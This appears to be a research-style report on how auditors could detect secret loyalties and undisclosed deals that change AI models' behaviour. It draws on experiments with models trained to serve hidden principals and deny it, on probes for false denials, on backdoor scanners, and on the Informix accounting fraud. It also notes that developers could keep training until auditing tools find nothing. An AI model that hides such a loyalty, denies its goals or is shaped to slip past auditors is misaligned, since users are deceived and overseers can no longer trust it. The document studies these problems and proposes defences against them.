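Auditors had no success until they knew whom the model served, and even then most attempts failed. The best results at levels 4 and 5 both came from direct questions, even though an earlier write-up of the experiment, with only ten answers per test, found that direct questions never worked. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of work that Lamerton co-wrote, repeats the earlier finding. Thirty answers is still a small sample, since a technique that fails 30 times out of 30 could have a true success rate of up to about 11%.

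Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays a role in long conversations with a model. They ran it 20 times per model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, it scored the altered models about the same as the unaltered ones. At level 5, they read the transcripts and saw the loyalty in 40% to 50% of the conversations with the altered models. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of those with the unaltered 1.5-billion-weight model, which tended to help extremists regardless of whom the extremists supported.

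To rule out this explanation, they repeated the level 5 audit on the 7-billion-weight model with the names of four other politicians. Three of Petri's four scores were clearly higher for the right politician. With the fixed techniques, the success rate was 18% for the right name and 4% to 8% for the others. This differential test, in which only the name changes, can show who benefits from a loyalty but not who asked for it.

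*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, an account by one participant in a July 2026 hackathon, describes a similar comparison on a model that the organisers supplied. The model denied having a hidden agenda. When the participant gave it business scenarios that differed only in the company name, it recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The account covers a single model and gives no counts, so it illustrates the method but does not show how often it works.

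The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models appeared reliably in conversations that resembled the training examples, but less often in Petri's conversations. In three further models, trained on data with a smaller share of planted examples, Petri triggered it in only 3 of 300 conversations. Some audits may have failed because the loyalty seldom appeared rather than because it was well hidden. The researchers expect that an attacker with more resources could make a loyalty more dependable. A more dependable loyalty would do more harm, but it might also give a well-informed auditor more to find.

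### Reading the training data

An auditor who can see the training data may not need to question the model. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each of three training sets and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data. They then counted how many of the conversations rated 5 they had planted themselves.

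| Planted share of the training set | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The paper concludes that this kind of monitoring identifies planted examples reliably and provides a primary line of defence. But the counts are too small to estimate any rate with much confidence. For one success in three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 79%. The monitor probably also missed many planted conversations, since about 12 of the 100 in the first set should have been planted and it gave its top rating to five.

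Missing some examples matters less here than elsewhere, because a single one could be enough. The planted conversation that the monitor caught in the most diluted set showed an assistant giving practical guidance for political violence. A human reviewer would have had to read only three conversations to find it, and could hardly have taken it for an innocent mistake. The remaining danger is that the sample contains no planted conversations, which would happen in about 4% of random samples of 100 when they make up 3.125% of the set.

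Training examples for a softer deal would look far less alarming. Suppose a developer has agreed to treat a president gently, and its training data includes several thousand polite, vague answers about the president's family. A monitor that looks for concerning conversations would probably rate each of them 1. An auditor would do better to compare the examples about this president with those about other heads of government, but would again need to know whom to check.

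Lamerton and Roger also warn that a trainer could pass on a behaviour through data that looks innocuous, so that reading the data would reveal nothing. The auditor also has to be sure that the data is complete. A developer that wanted to conceal a deal could leave out the relevant file, and what hired auditors can see depends on their agreement with the developer.

### Searching for an unknown principal

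In principle, an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the principal can try every combination. Lamerton and Roger suggest this, and point out that the cost soon becomes prohibitive. The number of runs is

runs = possible triggers × possible principals × runs per combination

Suppose the auditor can think of 1,000 triggers and 200 principals, and runs each combination 20 times, as Lamerton and Roger did with Petri. The search then takes 4 million runs. If the auditor knows the principal, it takes 1,000 × 20, or 20,000. (The figures for triggers and principals are only illustrative.)

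Knowing the principal also reduces false alarms. If each combination has a 1% chance of looking suspicious by accident, the full search produces about 2,000 false leads and the narrower one about 10. The auditor would have to investigate each lead with more runs and matched comparisons.

By the same arithmetic, an auditor who knew the trigger but not the principal would need only 4,000 runs. Yet auditors at level 3 knew this and found nothing, probably because they did not work through a list of politicians. Their prompts described the trigger but left out the name, and the model never supplied it.

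The name of the other party to a deal is also much easier to learn than the trigger, because it may appear in contracts, invoices and officials' diaries, while the trigger may be known only to the engineers who designed it. Even a list of the organisations with which a developer has agreements, without the terms, would therefore help an auditor. With ten names on the list, the auditor would need 200,000 runs instead of 4 million. The developer could give auditors the list without publishing it.

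The auditor would have to consider who else might benefit from each deal on the list, because the party that signs isn't always the one that benefits. If a communications ministry signed, the model might favour the president or the ruling party. An incomplete list could also do harm by leading the auditor to investigate ten innocent parties and miss the guilty one that was left off.

### Does access to the weights help?

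Lamerton and Roger used only black-box tests in their audits of the models themselves, and they suggested that looking inside a model might work better. Results from 2026 only partly support this.

AuditBench is a set of 56 altered models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate every model with different tools. The agent ended each investigation with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

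With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations of the main models. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, which does not require access to the model's internals. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. They helped somewhat on the easiest models, but on models with the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower than with chat alone. Some of these tools distracted the agent. One adjustment meant to make models more honest led them to report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

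AuditBench's success rates are much higher than Lamerton and Roger's partly because some of its behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. A more relevant example is a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and no tool that used the model's internals helped. But when another tool made the model write the users' messages as well as its own, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. This technique does not work on every loyalty. Lamerton and Roger used much the same one and learned nothing from it until they knew the politician's name.

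*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a component that auditors add to a model to make it report behaviours it has learned. In the paper's tests on AuditBench, the component outperformed every black-box tool and every earlier tool that used the model's internals.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to recognise when a model states something it believes to be false. They tested the probes on eight models that had hidden goals and denied them, asking each model whether it had a particular goal, which was sometimes its real one and sometimes not. On five of the eight, the probes distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997 (1 is perfect). The lowest AUC was 0.63.

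Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to act as it might under a commercial deal. It steered business customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denied doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt identified a free user, it caught 2%. The model behaved normally with free users, and the researchers suggest that it may not "believe" it has the goal in those conversations. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would therefore miss the arrangement, even with complete access to the weights. The auditor also has to ask about the right goal, so this method too depends on having a list of suspected goals.

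Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a simpler check, in which they asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The check's median AUC across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for one of their best probes. An auditor who could see those probabilities but not the internals might therefore have done about as well as one with access to the internals.

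Other tools need even more from the developer. The most direct attempt to detect a secret loyalty is *LoyalLens*, a small project by 2vane from July 2026. It perfectly separated a loyal model with 1.5 billion weights from a clean one, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. However, the clean model had gone through almost identical training, with only about 120 tokens of the answers changed, and an outside auditor would rarely have such a well-matched copy. The method also had to learn each principal separately, and what it learned about one did not carry over to another.

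Microsoft has built a scanner for backdoors, hidden behaviours that activate when a model encounters a particular trigger. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner works without advance knowledge of the behaviour. But it requires the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A loyalty that makes the model respond to a user's political views in varying words is harder to detect.

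### How far a planted loyalty resembles a deal

These experiments may make auditing look easier than it would be at a large AI company. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity.

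How the quirk was planted greatly affected how often it was found. One tool, an AI model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average. The rate was 16.3% on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another altered model, and about 11% when the researchers worked the quirk into a model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards. A developer carrying out a deal controls the ordinary training, so the lower figures are probably more relevant. Even these came from an easier kind of audit, in which the tool could compare the altered model with the original. Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models have no natural reference version, but a developer that made a deal could give the auditor the last version from before the agreement.

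A model with a planted behaviour should also otherwise resemble a normal one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that it must show the behaviour reliably and keep its general abilities, since a damaged model reveals little about how capable ones behave. According to the paper, the 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues reported only how often the planted behaviour occurred. Lamerton and Roger did check that their three main models stayed very close to the originals on harmless prompts. But their models are far less capable than the systems that OpenAI or Anthropic sells, and the effect of size is unclear. When auditors had both the name and the trigger, they succeeded 17% of the time against the largest of the three models and 5% against the smallest.

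The planted behaviours also differ from what a government or company is likely to request. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies loyalties by how widely they activate and how much freedom the model then has in how it acts. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted activates in very few conversations. A promise to be gentle about a president would affect anyone who asked about the president, so auditors would trigger it much more easily. But they would have more trouble recognising it, because chatbots often give vague answers, whereas the planted encouragement of political violence is abnormal. The 0% detection rates therefore can't be used to predict whether auditors would detect such a deal.

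### Are secret loyalties addressable?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have something definite to look for because a secret loyalty serves a specific principal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says auditors can test whether the model treats one entity as having a special influence on its actions compared with similar entities. The experiments support this when auditors have the principal's name. Swapping politicians revealed which one the model was loyal to, and probes caught false denials about Bird Labs. Lamerton and Roger's auditors could not get started without a name.

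The same authors warn that current defences may be inadequate because models may recognise when someone is testing them, traces of a loyalty may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a person, and an attacker inside the company could tamper with the monitoring software. They recommend that developers test for loyalty to particular principals and restrict access to the training process, even for executives.

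These measures mostly protect a company from someone who alters its model without permission. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* defines a secretly loyal AI as one whose loyalty is concealed even from its developer. In a deal, the developer has agreed to the change, so it would give the relevant engineers access, and it could tell whoever monitors the training data to ignore the new examples. It could also run the public auditing tools on the model before release and keep training until they found nothing.

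Government auditors could check such a developer by demanding the weights and the data. But Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* points out that while US agencies have good reason to look for a model's loyalty to its developer or to a foreign state, the executive branch has no such incentive to look for loyalty to itself. An auditor who reported to the White House would be badly placed to find a change the White House had asked for, even with complete access.

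## Audits paid for by the developer and the agreements auditors never see

A developer can hire outsiders to audit it and show them records the public never sees. The auditors may still miss a deal if the developer withholds it and they have no contact with the other party. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades because some companies have used side agreements to overstate their sales.

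### How side letters changed Informix's contracts

Informix was a Californian database company that sold much of its software through resellers, firms that buy licences and sell them on. In January 2000 it settled a case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Enforcement Action Brought Against Informix Corporation for Inflating Revenues by $295 Million* (2000) covers 1994 to early 1997, and its settlement order, *In the Matter of Informix Corporation* (2000), explains how the company inflated its revenues.

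Under the accounting rules of the time, a software company could count a sale as revenue on delivery only if the fee was fixed and the company had no further obligations to the buyer. Accountants presumed that a fee was not fixed if the customer had more than twelve months to pay.

In 1996 Informix sold $4.7 million of licences to a Japanese customer, which a Department of Justice indictment identifies as Fujitsu. Fujitsu wanted until late 1998 to pay. The Informix salesperson insisted that the contract set a final payment date of November 1997, but provided a side letter that allowed payment until November 1998. Informix's auditor, Ernst & Young, could read the whole signed contract and find nothing wrong. But because of the side letter, the fee no longer counted as fixed, so Informix should not have included the $4.7 million in its 1996 revenue.

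Other side agreements let customers cancel their orders or committed Informix to buying hardware from them, which would return much of what they had paid.

In April 1997 a former employee showed Informix's auditors customer correspondence that pointed to irregularities in Europe. The auditors recommended an investigation of about 20 customers. Management cut the number to five and had a law firm check whether the formal contracts were legally binding. The firm found that they were but did not consider whether side agreements affected the accounting. One of the five was a reseller that had bought $3.9 million of licences on condition that Informix return the money through a maintenance contract. The auditors proposed no adjustment to that sale.

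In June a finance employee told the auditors about the Fujitsu letter. The auditors said Informix would have to restate its 1996 accounts unless Fujitsu gave up the letter and got nothing in return. According to the SEC's later complaint against Informix's chief executive, Phillip White, he flew to Tokyo and obtained a letter cancelling the side agreement by promising that Informix would buy about $3 million of goods and services from Fujitsu, roughly what Fujitsu still owed. White gave the auditors the cancellation letter but hid the promise. When a member of the finance staff asked what the cancellation had cost, he said "a lot of aggravation". The auditors no longer required a restatement.

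Finance staff discovered the new agreement within weeks and told the auditors, and the board forced White out. Informix restated its 1996 profit of $97.8 million as a loss of $73.6 million. According to the SEC, the auditors learned about side agreements from current and former employees, not from checking contracts.

### Written statements, confirmations and liability

Auditors of listed US companies must now get a signed letter from a company's managers stating that they have disclosed all side agreements, written or oral. The requirement appears in the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AU Section 333*, an earlier text of the standard now numbered AS 2805. This wording took effect for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2014. The chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign, and if they refuse, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. Under the standard,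 the letter does not replace the auditor's own checks.

White's conduct shows why. Before Informix published its 1996 accounts, he signed a letter stating that none of the revenue was subject to refund or other concessions. According to the SEC's complaint, he learned of the Fujitsu letter the following summer, so he may have signed in good faith. In July 1997 he signed another letter to the auditors, which the SEC alleges he knew was false.

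Auditors can also ask the customer, a procedure called confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, describes how:

1. The auditor picks someone at the customer who knows the terms, and considers whether that person has a motive to mislead.
2. The auditor sends the request directly to the customer, so that the company cannot intercept or alter it. The request can state the terms and ask whether the customer agrees, or leave a blank for the customer to fill in. Blank forms may give more reliable evidence but fewer replies.
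3. The customer replies in writing, directly to the auditor. A spoken answer counts as no reply.
4. If no reliable reply comes, the auditor looks for other evidence, for example in the signed contract and its amendments.

For complex or unusual transactions with a significant risk, auditors should consider asking about undisclosed side agreements, including oral ones, if they have reason to believe any exist. An older PCAOB text on fraud lists a company's refusal to let auditors contact its customers as a warning sign.

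Fujitsu's cancellation letter looked much like a confirmation, and it was accurate, since Fujitsu had given up the first side agreement. But White delivered it himself, and it did not cover any later agreement. A blank form sent directly to Fujitsu, asking it to list all its agreements with Informix, would have been more likely to reveal the promise, though Fujitsu might still have left out an arrangement worth $3 million to it. Reading the signed contract instead would not have helped, because the contract itself was misleading.

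Auditors do not always carry out confirmations properly either. The PCAOB rewrote its standard on confirmations partly because its inspectors kept finding problems with them, according to the Federal Register (2023).

Executives who deceive an auditor also risk prosecution. The SEC's *Phillip E. White* records that White pleaded guilty to securities fraud in December 2003. In its civil case, the SEC cited, among other provisions, Rule 13b2-2, which forbids directors and officers to mislead auditors. The threat of prosecution did not stop White, but it gives other managers a reason to ask questions before they sign.

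### Who hires AI auditors, and what they see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of AI auditing up to the end of 2025. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they know the practice from inside but also have an interest in its growth.

Developers take part in audits voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. Assessors are funded by philanthropy and by developers, and one that publishes a damaging finding may lose access to the next model. Most of their contracts are confidential, and some developers do not name their assessors. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has issued a standard under which payment must not depend on the findings and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest. An evaluator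 that follows it still has a reason to want the developer to hire it again. In accounting, receiving more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client can call a firm's independence into question. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that level, because there are so few frontier developers.

These assessments are also narrow. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes them as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. They have mostly concerned biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception by models. Government institutes have a similar focus. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has ten members including the US, Britain and the European Union, works on measuring what advanced models can do. This work would not lead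 an auditor to investigate why a chatbot had begun to speak more politely about a president.

Most evaluators get only the access ordinary users have, seldom for more than a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues also list what the deepest pilots they knew of included, and the list does not mention contracts with customers or governments. It covers tests through the API, a few internal documents, the model's written reasoning, one staff interview, versions with fewer safeguards, and private statements by the company about particular claims.

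These agreements are also missing from the paper's long appendix of records that auditors might request. The appendix does include approval emails, signed statements by management, and inquiries to outside parties about the existence and extent of their "engagement". An auditor could use such an inquiry to ask a ministry or a business partner about a deal.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic risk report one of the first audits at AAL-1. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column is inferred from their descriptions.

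| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can examine | Would they find a secret deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Unlikely, because they largely take the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, training data and decision records; staff in several departments | Only if it left traces in the samples |
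| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Probably, if someone wrote it down |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Probably, though an oral promise might escape |

In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if developers and funders invested heavily. Auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, but a company with a side agreement may be deceiving them.

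Even the higher levels are not designed to detect deals. One of their main tools is compute accounting, in which auditors look for undeclared training by tracking how a company uses its processors. The paper's example of an AAL-3 finding is that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand gentle answers about a president takes very little computing power and could easily fall below that size, and adding a line to a system prompt requires no training.

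The proposal also covers four types of risk: misuse, behaviour that developers and users did not intend, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence. A softened answer fits none of them well, since the developer intended it. But the authors also want auditors to verify a company's claims. If a developer publicly claimed to have no undisclosed deals about its models' behaviour, an auditor could check that, provided the engagement covered such claims. If the developer claims nothing, the auditor has nothing to verify, and the authors accept that verification is then of limited value.

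### An accurate audit of the wrong version

Suppose a developer sells its chatbot worldwide and has agreed to give one country's state telephone company a copy fine-tuned to soften criticism of the president. Four million subscribers use this copy under the chatbot's ordinary name. An auditor receives the general version and asks it 200 questions about each of 50 heads of government. The general version refuses no more than 3% of the questions about any of them, and its answers about this president contain the same kinds of detail as its answers about the others.

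The auditor correctly reports that the version released on 1 March showed no special treatment of any head of government during four weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor also confirms that the tested model matches the one the public reaches through the API. The audit does not cover the telephone company's chatbot, though the company's subscribers may reasonably conclude that it does.

Brundage and colleagues call this error "portfolio blindness". They point out that developers keep many versions at once, including models fine-tuned for particular customers and copies that run in a customer's own data centre. The mission models in the Pentagon's paperwork and the reported Emirati ChatGPT would both belong to such a portfolio.

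To avoid the error, the auditor would need a list of every version the developer supplies to anyone, with its system prompt, router, filters and search index. The auditor should compare this list with records the developer keeps for other purposes. If the list contains 40 customised versions but billing records show 43 customers paying for one, the developer should explain the difference. Accountants do the same when they compare a company's list of sales with its bank statements. Billing records would miss a version supplied free of charge, so the auditor should also check delivery records and server logs.

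### Which accounting remedies would work

The signed letter would be easy to adopt, since Brundage and colleagues already include written management statements at AAL-1. A developer's chief executive could state that no agreement, settlement or accepted request affects how any version of its models behaves, except those in an attached list. The statement would have to cover oral promises and every customer. As with White's first letter, the chief executive might not know what a regional manager had promised. Auditors may also ask other people for statements, and here they should ask the heads of sales, government relations and model training.

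Deciding which deals are important enough to list would be harder. Financial auditors can limit many of the statements to material matters, which usually means those involving enough money to influence someone who relies on the accounts. But a promise about a president may involve no money and still affect four million users. The auditor and developer could instead agree to list every accepted request that changes answers about a named person, company or government.

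Confirmation should work best with commercial partners, because large companies are used to answering auditors' letters. An auditor could, for example, ask Axel Springer whether its contract with OpenAI promises prominence in ChatGPT. Someone who has settled a legal claim may be bound to secrecy, but the developer could waive that obligation for the audit. If the developer refused, the auditor could report the refusal.

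A foreign ministry is much less likely to reply, and a private auditor cannot compel it to. Fujitsu had little reason to care whether Informix's accounts were accurate, but a ministry that asked for gentler answers from a model has a direct interest in hiding the request. If the ministry never answers such letters, an auditor can learn nothing from its silence. Even a reply may be unreliable, as the US government's changing account of its OpenAI contract showed.

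Classified terms are another obstacle, because officials may be legally forbidden to discuss them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 auditors may need security clearances. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, but a developer could usually justify withholding a classified contract. The accounting rule on limits of scope is more useful. Under AU Section 333, an auditor who cannot carry out a necessary check on a material matter must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor could likewise state that the findings exclude all classified work. Readers would at least know that the developer does classified work and that nobody has vouched for it.

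The rule against misleading auditors covers audits of financial statements, not AI evaluations. Someone who lied to an AI evaluator might still be liable for breach of contract or ordinary fraud, depending on the circumstances. A developer's financial auditors probably read its biggest contracts, and a false answer to them could break the rule. But they would have little reason to ask about a clause on chatbot answers unless it affected revenue, for example by giving the customer a refund if the model criticised the president.

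Changing who pays would also help less than it does in accounting. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, regulators, business users and an industry-wide levy as other sources of funding. An insurer would care about deals that could lead to claims, but a deal to have a model treat a president gently seldom would. A regulator might belong to the government that made the request. A levy on all developers, run by an independent body, avoids both problems, but only if that body tells its auditors to look for deals.

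Oral understandings are the hardest to find. In accounting, a secret promise tends to come out when a payment doesn't arrive or a customer wants a refund. When one of Informix's European customers decided to exercise its right to a refund, White spent weeks urging it not to, because the claim would have exposed the side agreement. A promise to soften a chatbot's answers has no due date, and both sides can keep it for years without an unpaid bill to reveal it.

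But somebody at the developer still has to carry out the promise. An auditor could therefore start with the changes instead of the contracts. They could sample edits to prompts, filters and training data that affect answers about governments or companies, and ask who requested each one. The engineer who made an edit may know only that a manager wanted a better tone, but the auditor can then question the manager, who would have to lie to avoid naming the ministry.

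## Showing deals in confidence to trusted reviewers

An auditor has to search for deals that a developer may want to hide. The developer could instead show every deal to a reviewer who has promised confidentiality. The reviewer would tell the public only whether the deals fit the developer's published commitments, so military secrets and private settlements would stay out of public view.

The reviewer would need five things from the developer. The table gives an example of each, using the invented case of the government that wants gentler answers about its president.

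| The developer discloses | Example | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The other party | The communications ministry, on behalf of the president's office | Test whether the model treats the ministry, the president or the ruling party differently from similar ones |
| The behaviour requested | No company names in answers about the family's state contracts | Ask about those contracts and compare the request with the developer's promises |
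| Versions and users affected | The consumer app in every country, but not the API | Work out which promises apply |
| Duration | From 3 March until the next election | Repeat the tests after the election |
| Completeness | A signed statement that no other deal exists, written or oral | Hold the person who signed it responsible for omissions |

The developer should give reviewers the original wording, if any exists, because a summary could describe "no company names" as "a more respectful tone". The other party's name is especially useful, since auditors of models with a planted loyalty made almost no progress until they had the name.

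A reviewer's verdict on whether deals fit a developer's commitments is only as informative as those commitments. OpenAI has promised that localisation won't change the substance or balance of facts in its consumer products, so a reviewer could say that removing the company names from ChatGPT's answers broke that promise. Far fewer promises cover a model built for a ministry or an army, so almost any deal about such a model might pass. The reviewer should therefore also publish the number of deals, the kinds of organisation that made them and roughly how many users they affect. Readers can sometimes identify a party from a small number, for instance if a developer reports one private settlement in a year when only one person threatened to sue. Publishing ranges on a fixed date would reduce that risk.

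The other party would also have to accept the arrangement. Every agreement could include a standard clause that lets the developer show the terms to the reviewer. Some governments would refuse to sign, and the developer would then have to give up the deal or list it as withheld.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In the most ambitious recent example of confidential access, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment shows what a company will let a reviewer see and what it will let the reviewer publish. It did not cover deals, so its findings are no evidence about whether Anthropic has agreed to change Claude for anyone.

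METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes long extracts from the report that list what METR could examine. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but the two sides had agreed the scope in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

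In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as well as the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk freely. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

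Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

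The public still learned a good deal. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. Anthropic had also finished training three unreleased models since July, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

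The public could not check most of the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that people had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Reviewing deals would usually be easier, because a clause about company names is simpler to interpret than a set of research statistics. However, METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a reviewer who saw only the outline of a deal could also misjudge it.

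A second METR report published that day is closer to what a reviewer of deals would do. METR assessed the public version of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August by comparing it with the private version and other confidential data. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A reviewer could likewise compare a secret agreement with a public promise and report a conflict without quoting the agreement.

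METR has also developed a way to judge a company's redactions. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redactions were material. Under this test, the developer in the president's case might be allowed to withhold the name of the official who telephoned. The developer would find it much harder to justify hiding that a government had asked for the change, because users need that fact to judge the model's answers.

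### Employee-level access and its exclusions

In October 2026, before METR had finished its assessment, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives outsiders more access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters story, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material.

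Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. The first two exclusions could hide most of the evidence of a deal. A signed settlement is not usually privileged, but lawyers' advice about what it requires would be. "Customer data" may mean only what customers type into Claude, or it may also include their contracts and customised versions of the model. Someone hired to review deals would need a written guarantee of access to the contracts. They would also need a rule for legal files, such as having a separate lawyer read them and pass on any promise about a model's behaviour.

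### The Huawei centre and the problem of matching versions

Britain reviewed a company's secrets in this way for much longer. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government, which was concerned about the security of Huawei equipment in the country's phone networks. The centre's staff could read Huawei's unpublished source code. They held British security clearances, but Huawei employed them and paid for the centre. After a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement in 2013, the government created an oversight board, which published annual reports. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later chaired the board, and its members included Huawei executives.

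The board's reports describe a problem that any reviewer of an AI model would also face. Phone equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a build process produces from the source code programmers write. To show that it had reviewed the right code, the centre had to build its own binary from that code and compare it with the one in use. The centre had established "binary equivalence" if the two matched, apart from differences it could explain, such as the date of the build.

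Nearly a decade after the centre opened, it still could not do this reliably. In its 2019 report, the board said the work had exposed wider flaws in how Huawei built its software. Until Huawei corrected them, nobody could be sure that the code the centre had read was the code used to build the binaries in British networks. The board could therefore offer only limited assurance about the risks to national security, and it repeated this in 2020. The defects came from poor engineering, and the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. They had made the review unreliable even though Huawei had handed over its code.

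Part of this problem is easier for an AI model because its weights are a file. Hashes and attestation can show whether the version the reviewer tested is the one in use. The reviewer would also need to check the prompts, filters, routers and search index this way.

Checking how the weights were produced is harder. If the developer disclosed that it had fine-tuned the model on 3,000 answers about the president, the reviewer could repeat the fine-tuning. But small differences in the order of the examples or the behaviour of the chips would normally produce slightly different weights, so a mismatch would not prove that the developer had also used other examples. The developer could make the process exactly repeatable by fixing those details and keeping a full record, as Huawei needed to do with its builds, but this would slow training and would have to begin before the reviewer arrived.

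### What developers must give the EU's AI Office

The European Union already receives some of this material in confidence. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Chan explains, Measure 7.1 of the code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to submit their model specifications to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

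The measure requires more than the document a company publishes. Developers must hand over the system prompt and describe the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. They must also describe the versions of the model that are on the market or in use, including how their safeguards against systemic risks differ. In the code, systemic risks are dangers on a very large scale, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over AI.

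The measure could therefore cover a customer-specific version if the developer offers it in the EU. But the code covers differences between versions mainly because of systemic risks, so a developer could describe a ministry's chatbot in one line and leave out its political tone. An Emirati version that nobody in the EU can use would probably not appear at all. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would cover much of OpenAI's work for the Pentagon.

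The list does not include deals themselves. If the system prompt contained an instruction about a president, an honest developer would have to send it to the AI Office, but would not have to disclose that a government had asked for it or what the developer got in return. The Office might therefore detect the intended behaviour without learning who requested it or on what terms.

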